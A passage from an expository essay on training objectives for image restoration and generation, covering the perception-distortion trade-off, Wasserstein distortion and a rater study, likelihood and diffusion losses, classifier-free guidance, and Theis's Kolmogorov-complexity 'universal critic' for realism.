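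where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are positive constants. As $W$ approaches zero, $K$ grows without limit. Nearby inputs have to receive very different outputs, because a program that cannot draw at random can imitate scatter only by jumping about as the input changes.

Ohayon and colleagues trained a small network on the same normal distribution with noise, using an adversarial loss on pairs plus a penalty on changes in the output when the input changed slightly. Weakening the penalty brought the pairs closer to the real ones but made the output change more erratically. They also showed that an adversary can exploit this instability by slightly altering the input of a super-resolution system to change the decision of a program that uses the enlarged image. A user can also exploit it to see other images that might have been the original, by changing the input slightly and running the system again. A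 program that picks its output at random can avoid the instability, though two runs on the same photograph will then give different images.

### A weight that somebody has to choose

The usual way to train for both goals is to add them up:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)]+\lambda\,d(p_X,p_{\hat X}).$$

In practice an adversarial term replaces the divergence, because a discriminator that separates outputs from originals gives an estimate of how far apart their distributions are. SRGAN's loss has this form, with $\lambda$ set to 0.001. Blau and Michaeli point out that minimising the sum for a particular $\lambda$ gives the most realistic method at some level of distortion, and that changing $\lambda$ moves the method along the trade-off curve.

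With the normal distribution above, and the squared Wasserstein distance as the second term, the best method has $P=P^*/(1+\lambda)$. Setting $\lambda=1$ halves the distance from the originals, and $\lambda=9$ reduces it by nine tenths and raises the MSE to 0.57. Blau and Michaeli trained a series of networks with $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.3 to remove noise from the digit images. As $\lambda$ increased, the results went from blurred but accurate digits to sharp ones that were sometimes the wrong digit. One of these networks was as accurate as the method that chooses the most probable original, and its results were much more realistic.

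The sum is a scalar objective, so a single number is possible despite the trade-off. But choosing $\lambda$ requires deciding how much error a gain in realism is worth, and that decision can't be derived from a theorem. The engineer usually makes it before training, although the user bears the consequences. The investigator with the number plate would want $\lambda$ near zero, and the owner of the holiday photograph would want it much higher.

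Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026), in *Flow Map Denoisers*, call the right balance "strictly user-dependent". They train one network with a setting that moves its output from the posterior mean to a fully realistic image. For normally distributed data with the same variance in every direction, they prove that changing the setting traces the best possible trade-off curve exactly. On photographs of faces and animals it behaved similarly, without that guarantee. Such a setting removes the need to fix $\lambda$ in advance, but a phone that processes every picture automatically will still need a default.

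### How much the theorems prove

The first half of Theorem 2, that $P(D)$ never rises as $D$ increases, is true almost by definition. $P(D)$ is the best realism among all methods with a distortion of at most $D$. Allowing more distortion only adds methods to choose from, so the best cannot get worse. This doesn't guarantee a trade-off, because the curve could be flat. If the most accurate method were already perfectly realistic, $P(D)$ would be zero throughout. Theorem 1 shows that no distortion measure guarantees that the most accurate method is perfectly realistic, so the case against distortion measures depends on Theorem 1.

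Theorem 1 doesn't give the size of the mismatch. In the case with only −1 and 1, if 1 occurs 60% of the time and distortion is the share of wrong answers, the best method answers 1 in 61.6% of cases. Its outputs have the wrong distribution, as the theorem requires, but even an ideal judge would tell them from originals only 50.8% of the time. For squared error on photographs, the mismatch is easy to see because it appears as blur. Under the theorem, a better distortion measure could still produce a mismatch too small for anyone to notice.

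People don't see distributions either. Someone who enlarges a photograph sees one result and doesn't know how often each kind of result should occur. In the three-valued example, the method that never answers 0 gives only −1 and 1, both ordinary values. Similarly, an image restorer that always chose the most common kind of brickwork could satisfy every customer and still fail the ideal judge. A definition based on distributions penalizes a generator that keeps producing the same convincing face, but it doesn't explain how a person can see that something is wrong with a single image. Universal critics, which score individual images, are an attempt to explain this.

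### Modelling the observer instead of the data

Qiu, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein Distortion*, start from this last objection. They regard fidelity and realism as two attempts to describe the differences a person would perceive, and combine them in one distortion measure based on how the eye works.

People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze. If you look at one word on a page, you can tell that there is text a few lines away, but you can't read it. According to the models of vision that Qiu and colleagues draw on, the brain keeps only summary statistics of each region away from the centre, such as how rough or stripy it is, and the regions get larger with distance. Someone looking at a person on a lawn would therefore not notice if every blade of grass in the background had moved, as long as it was still the same kind of grass.

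To compare two images, the program first computes features at every location, for example with VGG. Around each location $n$ it then pools the nearby features into a distribution, in which closer features have more weight. The pooling width $\sigma$ sets how far the region extends and can differ from place to place. The distortion is the average over all $N$ locations of the Wasserstein distance between the two images' local distributions, $y$ and $\hat y$, raised to a power $p$:

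$$D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}W_p^p\big(y_{n,\sigma(n)},\,\hat y_{n,\sigma(n)}\big).$$

To save time, Qiu and colleagues compare only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of each feature, which gives $(\mu-\hat\mu)^2+(s-\hat s)^2$.

The one-pixel stripes that both MSE and SSIM failed on show the effect of the width. The table uses this shorter formula, with pixel brightness as the only feature and weights that fall off exponentially.

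| Change to the stripes | $\sigma=0$ | $\sigma=1$ pixel | Very large $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift sideways by one pixel | 0.36 | 0.016 | 0 |
| Replace with flat grey | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Brighten by 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With no pooling, the measure is the ordinary MSE. With a pooling width of one pixel, the shifted stripes score far better than the grey field, and with wide pooling they score as well as the original. Brightness alone would be too crude in practice, because an image with its pixels scrambled would also get a perfect score of zero under wide pooling. Using features that respond to edges and patterns prevents this.

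Qiu and Wagner (2024), in *Low-Rate, Low-Distortion Compression with Wasserstein Distortion*, prove that the measure has the intended limits. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, it becomes a point-by-point comparison of features. As $\sigma$ grows without limit, it becomes the distance between the two images' underlying feature distributions. The second result holds for textures, where a large enough sample has the same statistics as the whole.

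Wasserstein distortion compares an output with an original, so by Theorem 1, minimizing it can produce outputs with the wrong distribution, but this failure may be harmless. In the two-pixel example with wide pooling, both edges have the same mean and standard deviation, so either one scores zero whichever was the original, while flat grey scores 0.25. A program that always output (0, 1) would therefore be optimal. Its outputs would all be sharp, even though their distribution would be wrong.

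### Pebbles, lawns and lettering

To find out which differences the measure does not penalise, Qiu and colleagues started from random pixels and had an optimiser change them, in up to 4,000 steps, until the distortion from a reference image was small. This is a severe test because the optimiser can produce any image that scores well. When the reference was a photograph of pebbles and the width was near zero, the optimiser recovered the original. With a very large width, it produced different pebbles of the same kind. At a width of about 40, each pebble in the copy still had a counterpart in the original but differed from it in size, shape and markings.

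Qiu and colleagues found by analysis that some pairs of plainly different images score zero if every pixel in the pooling region has equal weight. For example, a pattern that repeats every three pixels has the same statistics as a shifted copy of itself in any window three pixels wide. Weights that fall off gradually avoid this, and they prove that with suitable weights and any finite width, only images with identical features score zero.

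For ordinary photographs, they used a map of where people look, setting the width to zero in high-attention areas and increasing it with distance from them. When the rest of the image was mostly texture, the copies were plausible replacements for the originals. Other copies were convincing only if the viewer kept looking at the main subject. In one, the foul lines on a sports field were in the wrong place, which they attributed to VGG's difficulty with long straight lines.

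### The rater study

The best evidence for the measure comes from image compression, where a codec turns a picture into a small file and later rebuilds it. Theorists treat compression as a trade-off between fidelity, realism and file size, as *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) explains. In *Good, Cheap, and Fast*, Ballé, Versari and colleagues (2024) started with C3, an existing codec that fits a small neural network to each picture. They replaced its pixel error with Wasserstein distortion and gave it a fixed supply of random noise, which it could use to build textures such as grass without storing every blade.

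Ballé and colleagues compared ten compression methods on 41 photographs, mostly at three file sizes each, which made 29 combinations. Raters saw part of an original next to two rebuilt versions and chose the one that looked more similar to it. The researchers calculated an Elo score for each combination from 16,659 of these choices. C3 trained on Wasserstein distortion scored much higher than C3 trained on pixel error. It scored slightly lower than HiFiC, an adversarial codec, but needed less than 1% of the computation HiFiC uses to rebuild a picture.

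They then tested how well various measures predicted the raters' choices. LPIPS and DISTS, two of the measures in the table, also compare images by their neural-network features.

| Measure | Single choices predicted | Pearson correlation with Elo scores | Rank correlation with Elo scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 61.3% | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| LPIPS | 70.0% | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| DISTS | 67.4% | 0.73 | 0.72 |
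| Wasserstein distortion, with predicted gaze | 72.9% | 0.94 | 0.91 |

A Pearson correlation of 0.94 means that the 29 scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the measure. This is a strong result for a formula not fitted to any human ratings, but the correlation is between averages over all 41 photographs. On single choices, Wasserstein distortion matched raters' choices only about three percentage points more often than LPIPS. Raters agree with each other on such choices only about 80% of the time, so much of the remaining error may be unavoidable for any formula.

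Two of the ten methods, which account for six of the 29 combinations, were trained on Wasserstein distortion itself. People liked these six. If training had exploited a weakness in the measure, they would have scored well on it and poorly with people, so this is direct evidence against the idea that optimising a measure must make it unreliable. The optimisation pressure was limited, however, because each file had a fixed size and the codec's network was small.

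With the same pooling width everywhere, the codec treated the lettering on a camera lens as texture and produced marks that looked like letters but spelled nothing. The lettering became legible when a second network predicted where people would look and the width was narrowed there. In another photograph, that network missed some background text, which stayed visibly garbled.

Ballé and colleagues call their choice of features and widths "entirely ad-hoc". Later work suggests that the features matter a good deal. In *FaceNet versus VGG Features in Wasserstein Distortion for Face Image Compression* (2026), participants compared two versions of 20 face pictures, compressed to about the same size, and in 72.5% of judgments preferred the version made with features from a face-recognition network to the one made with VGG features. The measure is therefore a general method that still requires someone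 to decide, for each kind of picture, what a viewer would notice. *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* (2026) credits Wasserstein distortion with a part in a state-of-the-art codec but still counts it as one of the stand-ins for what the viewer will perceive.

A codec also has an advantage over super-resolution because it has access to the original when it makes the file. It can measure the statistics of a lawn and store them. In super-resolution, the original is available only during training, and a small green patch might have been grass or moss. The output with the lowest expected distortion would then have statistics between those of the two, which could bring back the averaging problem at the level of textures. The rater study did not test this. An image made from a text prompt has no original to measure.

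## Cross-entropy and likelihood as objectives for image synthesis

A text prompt comes without an original, but engineers have hundreds of millions of real images to learn from. The natural objective is therefore likelihood, the probability that a model gives to real images. If $q(x)$ is the model's probability for image $x$, training minimises the average of its negative logarithm over $M$ training images:

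$$L=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log q(x_m).$$

The cross-entropy objective for image synthesis is the same one used to train a classifier to distinguish cats from dogs, except that every possible image is its own class. In a text-to-image model, the probability of each image also depends on the prompt.

With enough training images, $L$ approaches $H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, where $p$ is the distribution of real images and $q$ is the model's distribution. The entropy $H(p)$ is the same for every model, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero only if $q=p$. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's outputs are distributed exactly like real images, which is perfect realism in Blau and Michaeli's sense.

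### Predicting each pixel separately

How well maximizing likelihood works depends on which distributions the model can represent. Suppose every real image has two pixels, each dark (0) or light (1), and half of the images are (0, 1) and half are (1, 0). A network that predicts each pixel independently does best by giving "light" a probability of 0.5 in both places. A joint model gives a probability to each whole pair, so it can assign 0.5 to each real image and 0 to (0, 0) and (1, 1).

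| Pair | Real images | Separate pixels | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| (0, 1) | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| (1, 0) | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| (1, 1) | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Cross-entropy per image | | 1.39 | 0.69 |

Half of the samples from the separate-pixel model are pairs that never occur, even though its prediction for each pixel is correct. The problem gets much worse as images grow. If the real images are 8 × 8 pixels and show one of two striped patterns, a model that gives every pixel a separate probability of 0.5 produces a valid image about once in 9 billion billion samples.

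Engineers can build a joint model by predicting the pixels in order, each from the ones before it:

$$q(x)=\prod_{i} q(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

In the two-pixel case, the first pixel has a probability of 0.5 and the second is then certain. Each factor is still trained with ordinary cross-entropy, so the problem was predicting the pixels separately, not the loss. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) describes NVIDIA's image generator of November 2026, which uses the same factorization with codes in place of pixels. A separate network turns each 16 × 16 block of pixels into one of 196,560 codes, and the generator predicts the codes one after another. A 1024 × 1024 image takes 4,096 codes.

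### High likelihood, bad pictures

Even a joint model with an excellent likelihood can produce terrible pictures. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, give a short proof. Take a good model $g$ and a model $n$ that produces only noise, and draw from $g$ 1% of the time and from $n$ 99% of the time. For any image $x$,

$$\log\big[0.01\,g(x)+0.99\,n(x)\big]\;\ge\;\log g(x)-\ln 100 .$$

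The mixture therefore loses at most 4.61 nats of log-likelihood (a nat is about 1.44 bits), although 99 of every 100 samples are noise. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so a good model that needs 3 bits per value needs about 6,390 nats in total. Adding the noise raises the 3 bits per value to 3.002, while the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats. On larger images the total is much larger, but the loss is still at most 4.61 nats.

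The failure is hard to notice because the image is large. In the two-pixel example, mixing the perfect joint model with 99% noise would double the cross-entropy from 0.69 to 1.38, which would be obvious.

Training would not normally end in such a mixture. If the 99% were an adjustable parameter, gradient descent would quickly reduce it, because every reduction lowers the loss. The proof shows that a likelihood score is a very poor guide to how a model's samples look, but it doesn't show that training on likelihood must fail.

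Training on likelihood is more likely to go wrong when the model is too simple for the data. Suppose half the data lie at −1 and half at 1, and the model is a single normal distribution. Likelihood is highest when the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so 38% of the model's samples fall within 0.5 of zero, where there are no data. This happens because the loss is an average over real images only. It rises sharply if the model gives a real image almost no probability, but giving probability to impossible images raises it only by leaving less for real ones. When Theis and colleagues fitted a single normal distribution to clustered data, maximizing likelihood spread the distribution over the gaps between clusters. Minimizing the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which adversarial training can approximate, gave a distribution that fitted one cluster well and missed the rest of the data.

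A model can also produce good pictures but have a poor likelihood. A program that stores the training images and returns one at random produces perfect samples, but gives any new image a probability of zero. Adding imperceptible noise to the stored images makes the probability positive but still tiny. If the noise has a standard deviation of one grey level, and the closest stored image differs from a new one by 20 grey levels at every value, the new image has a negative log-likelihood of roughly 617,000 nats, compared with 6,390 under the good model.

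Researchers often check for this kind of copying by showing each sample next to the training image with the smallest pixel error. Theis and colleagues found that a model that copies can easily pass this check. In one of their examples, shifting a training image by two pixels was enough to make a different image its nearest neighbour.

Likelihood does measure something useful, the file size that lossless compression based on the model could achieve. Even the mixture with 99% noise would be good at filling in a missing part of a photograph, because the visible part would be so improbable as noise that nearly all the weight would shift to the good model. Theis and colleagues also cite an experiment in which models with higher likelihood fooled human observers more often, though it used small image patches and tested only models trained on likelihood.

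### Diffusion training as weighted likelihood

Diffusion models seem to have nothing to do with likelihood, because their usual loss is the squared error in predicting the noise. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, show that the two are closely related. Let $z_\lambda=\alpha x+\sigma\varepsilon$ be an image $x$ mixed with random noise $\varepsilon$, and let $\lambda=\ln(\alpha^2/\sigma^2)$ measure how strong the image is relative to the noise. All the common diffusion losses then have the form

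$$L_w=\frac12\int w(\lambda)\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\varepsilon(z_\lambda)-\varepsilon\rVert^2\,d\lambda,$$

where $\hat\varepsilon$ is the network's prediction of the noise. They differ only in the weight $w$ given to each noise level. If $w$ is 1 everywhere, minimising the loss maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood (the "ELBO" of the title).

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) dropped the weights that likelihood requires. Its simpler loss gives less weight to images with very little noise, so training focuses on harder cases. Many current systems use flow matching, in which the network predicts the difference between the noise and the image, $\varepsilon-x$. Every text-to-image model examined in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) was trained with this loss. The table shows the weights that follow from Kingma and Gao's formulas, relative to the weight at an even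 mixture of image and noise.

| Share of noise | Likelihood bound | Noise prediction (a common version) | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.22 | 9 |

When an image is 10% noise, the network only has to work out grain and the finest texture, while at 90% noise even the layout is uncertain. Lossless compression has to store grain as exactly as a face, so likelihood gives a lot of weight to detail that viewers hardly notice. Flow matching shifts that weight to the large structures.

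Kingma and Gao prove that if the weight never falls as the noise increases, the loss is the same likelihood bound applied to training images with noise added. Flow matching meets this condition, so many of today's generators are arguably trained on a version of likelihood. But the theorem holds for every such weighting, so it can't be used to choose the one that gives the best pictures. Kingma and Gao did that by experiment, replacing the usual noise-prediction weights with five versions of a smooth curve on images of 64 × 64 pixels. Four of the five lowered the Fréchet distance, a score for whole sets of generated images where lower is better, and the best reduced it from 1.85 to 1.68.

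### Why the squared error does not blur the samples

Squared error makes the network predict averages but, as in super-resolution, working in small steps keeps them from blurring the result. Suppose the original is either 1 or −1, with equal probability, and that the program starts from pure noise, which happens to be 0.5. At noise share $t$, the network estimates the average original $m$ that fits the current value $z$. The program then lowers the noise share by $\Delta$ and moves to

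$$z-\Delta\,\frac{z-m}{t}.$$

| Number of steps | Averages estimated along the way | Final output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0, 0.17, 0.54, 1.00 | 1.00 |

With one step, the output is 0, which is the average of the originals but not one of them. With four steps, the early averages raise the value until only one original is still plausible, and the last average is that original. Starting from −0.5 would have led to −1. Since the starting noise is positive half the time, the program produces each value as often as it occurs in the data.

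Squared error can train a model to sample images instead of producing a single best guess. Kingma and Gao note that with perfect predictions at every noise level, a program can reverse the addition of noise exactly and so recover the whole distribution of images. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0 takes 40 steps to generate an image, according to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026). A four-step version needed additional training with a different objective.

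### The losses of the autoencoder

Most diffusion models work on images compressed by an autoencoder. Its encoder network turns an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, and its decoder network turns the grid back into an image. *Pixel-Space Post-Training of Latent Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Motwani and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design, in which a colour image of 512 × 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 × 64 cells with four numbers each, 48 times fewer values. The generator learns the distribution of these grids, so its likelihood covers only what the encoder keeps, which is determined by the autoencoder's training loss.

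The Qwen team sets out its choice in the *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026):

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{1}+\lambda_{\text{lpips}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{lpips}}+\lambda_{\text{align}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_1$ is the absolute pixel error and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{lpips}}$ is the LPIPS distance. The alignment term pulls the compressed grid towards the features of DINOv2, a network trained to recognise what images contain, so that a diffusion model learns the grids faster. The team applies this term strictly at first and relaxes it later so that the pixels can be more accurate.

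The team removed the adversarial loss that autoencoders conventionally include to sharpen detail. They found that pixel error and LPIPS give sharp results without it, given enough data and training. NVIDIA's developers kept the adversarial loss. They give absolute pixel error a weight of 1, LPIPS and DINOv2 features 0.1 each, and the adversarial term 0.5. *SpeeDiff* (2026) also keeps an adversarial term, alongside squared error and LPIPS. *DiffusionBench* (2026) compared autoencoders and found that FLUX.2, a widely used model from 2025, had the best Fréchet distance, but notes that it is unclear how FLUX.2's developers trained it.

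To choose these weights, engineers have to generate images with each version of the autoencoder and compare them. They can't rely on reconstruction accuracy because, as *Lossless Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) points out, more accurate reconstruction doesn't necessarily give better generated images.

A small error in the grid can also become a large visible one after decoding. Zhang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a generator with an extra loss term, the squared error between decoded images, and compared it with the same generator fine-tuned in the usual way. At least five paid annotators judged the results for each of 600 prompts. The version with the extra term had fewer visible flaws in 32.8% of comparisons and more in 9.3%; the rest were ties. Pixel error is a poor measure of the quality of finished images, but it was useful here as one part of the training loss. When they used it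 alone, the main subject was very clear but the background was too blurred.

Some generators work directly on pixels, without an autoencoder. The survey *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes such models reaching good quality through careful choices of noise schedule, loss weighting and network design. This weakens the case that perceptual losses are necessary, although developers have added them to pixel models too. Two of the three configurations in *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining* (2026) include LPIPS with a weight of 0.1 over part of the range of noise levels.

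### Classifier-free guidance

After training, most systems don't sample from the distribution they have learned. They change it with classifier-free guidance, a method introduced by Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the program occasionally leaves out the prompt (10% of the time for Qwen-Image-2.0), so that the network also learns to generate images without one. When generating, the program makes two predictions, $x_c$ with the prompt and $x_u$ without it, and exaggerates the difference:

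$$x_g=(1+w)\,x_c-w\,x_u .$$

In a model that predicts codes, the formula applies to the log probabilities. Suppose the next code can be A, B or C, and the prompt makes A more likely and C less likely.

| Code | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Guided, $w=1$ | Guided, $w=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 77% | 99.4% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 18% | 0.6% |
| C | 50% | 20% | 5% | under 0.01% |

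If the column "With the prompt" matches real images, it has the lowest possible cross-entropy, and guidance raises it. At $w=5$, the program picks A almost every time. This is a realistic setting, as *Computational Tradeoffs in Image Synthesis* (2024) uses a scale of 5 for diffusion models and 8 for models that predict the next code.

Guidance reduces variety to improve image quality. In a simple two-dimensional test, *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) shows that it removes stray samples but crowds the rest into the centre of the distribution. In figures that Kingma and Gao collected, guidance improved the Fréchet distance of DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model making images of 256 × 256 pixels, from 9.62 to 2.27. Their own model, with its adjusted noise weights, gained much less, from 2.40 to 2.12, and at 128 × 128 pixels it got slightly worse, from 1.75 to 1.78. Guidance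 may therefore partly compensate for models that haven't learned the distribution well. Still, no likelihood calculation determines the value of $w$, so someone has to choose it by deciding how much variety to lose for cleaner pictures.

### The objection from imitation

Photorealistic generators exist, although nobody trained them on a formula for photorealism. In the experiment by Kamali and colleagues, people mistook generated images for real ones about a quarter of the time. Grace (2022) makes a similar point about face generators in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, while discussing whether AI systems could learn human values from examples. A face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face, so a written description that omitted the nose would fail badly. But systems trained to imitate faces almost never leave it out. Grace compares leaving out the nose to a mistake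 a child might make when drawing a face from memory, and argues that deep learning picks up what faces look like better than people can describe it.

The objection is valid but incomplete. Likelihood is a scalar objective that a computer can calculate, and training on versions of it has produced images that pass as photographs. It also avoids the main danger of optimising a quality score, which is finding images where the score is wrong. A generator that draws samples does not search for the highest-scoring image, so it has no particular tendency to find these errors.

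Training a model to imitate images produces a sampler, which doesn't measure how good a particular image is. By default, NVIDIA's system generates up to four candidates for each image and uses a separate model that can interpret pictures to choose the best. The generator's own probabilities would be a poor guide, because a highly probable image isn't necessarily realistic. Developers who want to improve on imitation, for example by further training on people's preferences, also need a quality score for individual images, and likelihood doesn't provide one.

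A model that imitated its training images perfectly would also reproduce their faults. If 5% of the images carried a watermark, so would 5% of its output. NVIDIA's developers therefore removed watermarked and low-quality images from their collection. About one in eight of the remaining 374 million examples came from another image generator, Z-Image, and the new model could learn that generator's faults as well. The Qwen team filtered out blurred and heavily compressed images when training its autoencoder, because they made fine detail harder to learn.

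Some of these faults would not matter for photorealism alone, since a blurry snapshot usually passes as a photograph, but developers remove them because they also want images that look good. Filters for image quality and visual appeal selected part of the training data for Qwen-Image-2.0, and the last 10,000 or so steps of its supervised training used images that people had helped select for their aesthetic quality. The loss formula can stay the same throughout this process. The choice of examples defines a good picture, and people and learned filters make that choice by judging one image at a time.

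## Attempts to define realism mathematically

People who select training images can judge a photograph without seeing any others. In *What makes an image realistic?*, Theis (2024) asks what a formula would need in order to do the same. He looks for a function $U$ that takes one image $x$ and returns a low number if $x$ is realistic and a high number if it isn't. By "realistic" he means that $x$ could plausibly have come from a chosen distribution $P$. A scan of a handwritten digit is realistic if $P$ is the distribution of handwritten digits, but unrealistic if $P$ is the distribution of photographs.

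To be useful for training, the function also has to give a high score to faults that nobody has seen yet, because an optimiser would find any that the function missed.

### High probability

The simplest candidate is $-\log P(x)$, which is low for probable images. (Logarithms in this section are to base 2, so the results are in bits.) Theis uses coin flips to show why it fails. Suppose a program simulates a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. If it printed 1,000 heads in a row, we would suspect a bug. Yet that is the most probable sequence, about 300 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 510 heads. We never see it because sequences with about 510 heads are so numerous that one of them almost always comes up.

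The same thing happens with images. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) trained a pixel-by-pixel model on CIFAR10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs of animals and vehicles. Encoding new photographs from the same collection with the model took an average of 2.21 bits per colour value. Images of a single flat colour took only 0.25 bits, which means the model assigned them a far higher probability than the photographs.

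Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, steered diffusion models towards their most probable images and got blurred pictures and cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring photographs of faces always raised their likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. An optimiser that maximised probability would therefore bring back the blur that squared error causes in super-resolution.

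We could try to repair the measure by testing a feature of the data instead. Counting heads would reject the sequence of 1,000 heads, but rejecting one that strictly alternates between heads and tails would take another test, for alternation. A workable definition has to limit which tests count, because every sequence has some feature that no other sequence shares, and applying every possible test would reject them all.

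For continuous values, the ranking also depends on the scale. If a quantity $x$ follows an exponential distribution with rate 1, values near zero have the highest density. If we record $e^{-x}$ instead, all values have the same density.

### Typicality

A real sample is rarely the most probable one, but its probability is usually close to a predictable level. For long sequences, $-\log P(x)$ is nearly always close to the entropy $H$, which is its average value. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed testing whether inputs are typical instead of whether they are probable. For one image, the score would be

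$$\big|-\log P(x)-H\,\big|.$$

Requiring an image to have a typical probability rejects flat images, because they are much too probable. With a fair coin, however, every sequence of 1,000 flips has a probability of $2^{-1000}$, so all of them are typical by this criterion, including 1,000 heads.

Theis gives a second example, in which $P$ is normally distributed random noise. The probability then depends only on the sum of the squared pixel values. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, this sum is about 1,000 for an image of 1,000 pixels. A flat image in which every pixel is 1 and a chessboard of 1s and −1s have the same sum. An optimiser would adjust the contrast until the sum was right, without changing the pattern. Typicality is therefore necessary but not sufficient for realism.

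Theis argues that we want to know how probable it is that $x$ came from $P$, but both measures give the probability of $x$ assuming that it did.

### Divergences and adversarial critics

Divergences compare the generator's whole distribution $Q$ with $P$. One example is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[\log Q(x)-\log P(x)\big].$$

This divergence averages over the generator's own outputs, so it penalises bad samples heavily. Likelihood training minimises the same divergence with $P$ and $Q$ swapped. However, a divergence can't score a single picture of unknown origin.

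The maximum mean discrepancy, a family of divergences, can be estimated by comparing the average features of two sets of images. For a single image, one could compare its small patches with patches from many photographs, which is roughly how the no-reference score NIQE works. But a real photograph of thick fog could then score as unrealistic, because its patches look nothing like the average.

Adversarial training does give every image a score. For the divergence above, the best possible discriminator, or critic, is, apart from a constant,

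$$T_Q(x)=\log Q(x)-\log P(x).$$

The critic depends on $Q$, the generator it was trained against. Suppose $P$ is the distribution of 1,000 fair coin flips and the generator always outputs 1,000 heads. The best critic gives that sequence a score of 1,000 and every other sequence minus infinity. If the generator switches to alternating heads and tails, the old critic gives the new output minus infinity, which means perfectly realistic. Neural network critics are less extreme, but engineers have to keep retraining them for the same reason. Theis blames this dependence for the well-known instability of adversarial training.

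### The universal critic

Theis replaces the generator's distribution with a mixture of every distribution that a computer program can calculate:

$$S(x)=\sum_n \pi_n Q_n(x).$$

The weights $\pi_n$ can favour short programs, so that a program of 50 bits, for example, gets a weight of about $2^{-50}$. The result is a critic that doesn't depend on any particular generator:

$$U(x)=\log S(x)-\log P(x)=-\log P(x)-K(x).$$

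The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$. It equals $-\log S(x)$ up to a constant that depends on the programming language. The idea comes from algorithmic information theory, where $U$ has long been known as randomness deficiency.

The table applies the formula to 1,000 flips of a fair coin, assuming that the basic instructions of a program take about 50 bits.

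| Sequence | $-\log P$ | Shortest program | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 1,000 bits | About 50 bits | About 950 |
| Heads and tails alternating | 1,000 bits | About 50 bits | About 950 |
| 700 heads in no particular order | 1,000 bits | About 940 bits | About 60 |
| An ordinary sequence | 1,000 bits | About 1,000 bits | About 0 |

All four sequences are equally probable and equally typical, yet only the last one gets a low score. Most sequences have no description shorter than themselves, so a program that outputs one has to list the flips one by one. False alarms are rare because fewer than $2^{980}$ programs are shorter than 980 bits, so fewer than one in a million sequences can score above 20. The critic also solves the problem of having too many tests, since a pattern counts against a sequence only if describing the pattern takes fewer bits than it saves.

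Unlike probability and typicality, the score $U$ indicates whether an image is likely to have come from $P$. If we treat $\pi_n$ as the prior probability that program $n$ produced the image, each extra bit of $U$ halves the probability that the image came from $P$.

Measurements by Serrà and colleagues show how this would work for images. In the next table, $P$ is their model, and the totals are for all 3,072 values of an image.

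| Image | $-\log P$ | Shortest program | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flat colour | 770 bits | About 75 bits | About 700 |
| Photograph | 6,790 bits | 6,790 bits or more, on average | 0 or less, on average |
| Random noise | 25,250 bits | About 24,580 bits | About 680 |

Flat images are very probable and noise is very improbable, but the two get similar scores. A flat image can be described with just 24 bits for its colour, plus a few instructions. Noise has no short description, but storing its values directly takes fewer bits than encoding them with a model of photographs.

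### How many images the observer has seen

The average score of a generator's outputs is closely related to the divergence. Theis proves that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)-\log\frac{1}{\pi_Q}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[U(x)]\;\le\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

The upper limit holds because no distribution, including the mixture $S$, predicts the outputs of $Q$ better than $Q$ itself. The lower limit holds because the mixture includes $Q$ with weight $\pi_Q$. The term $\log(1/\pi_Q)$ is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the generator. For the program that always prints 1,000 heads, the divergence is 1,000 bits and the description takes 50, so the average score is between 950 and 1,000 bits.

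The limits are much less informative for a generator that has memorised its training set and returns a stored photograph at random. A description of this generator must include every stored photograph, so the lower limit is far below zero and the generator can pass. Theis considers this the right result, because each output is a real photograph and nobody could tell from a single one that the generator was copying.

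An observer who sees several outputs can notice the copying. For a batch of $B$ images, the critic becomes

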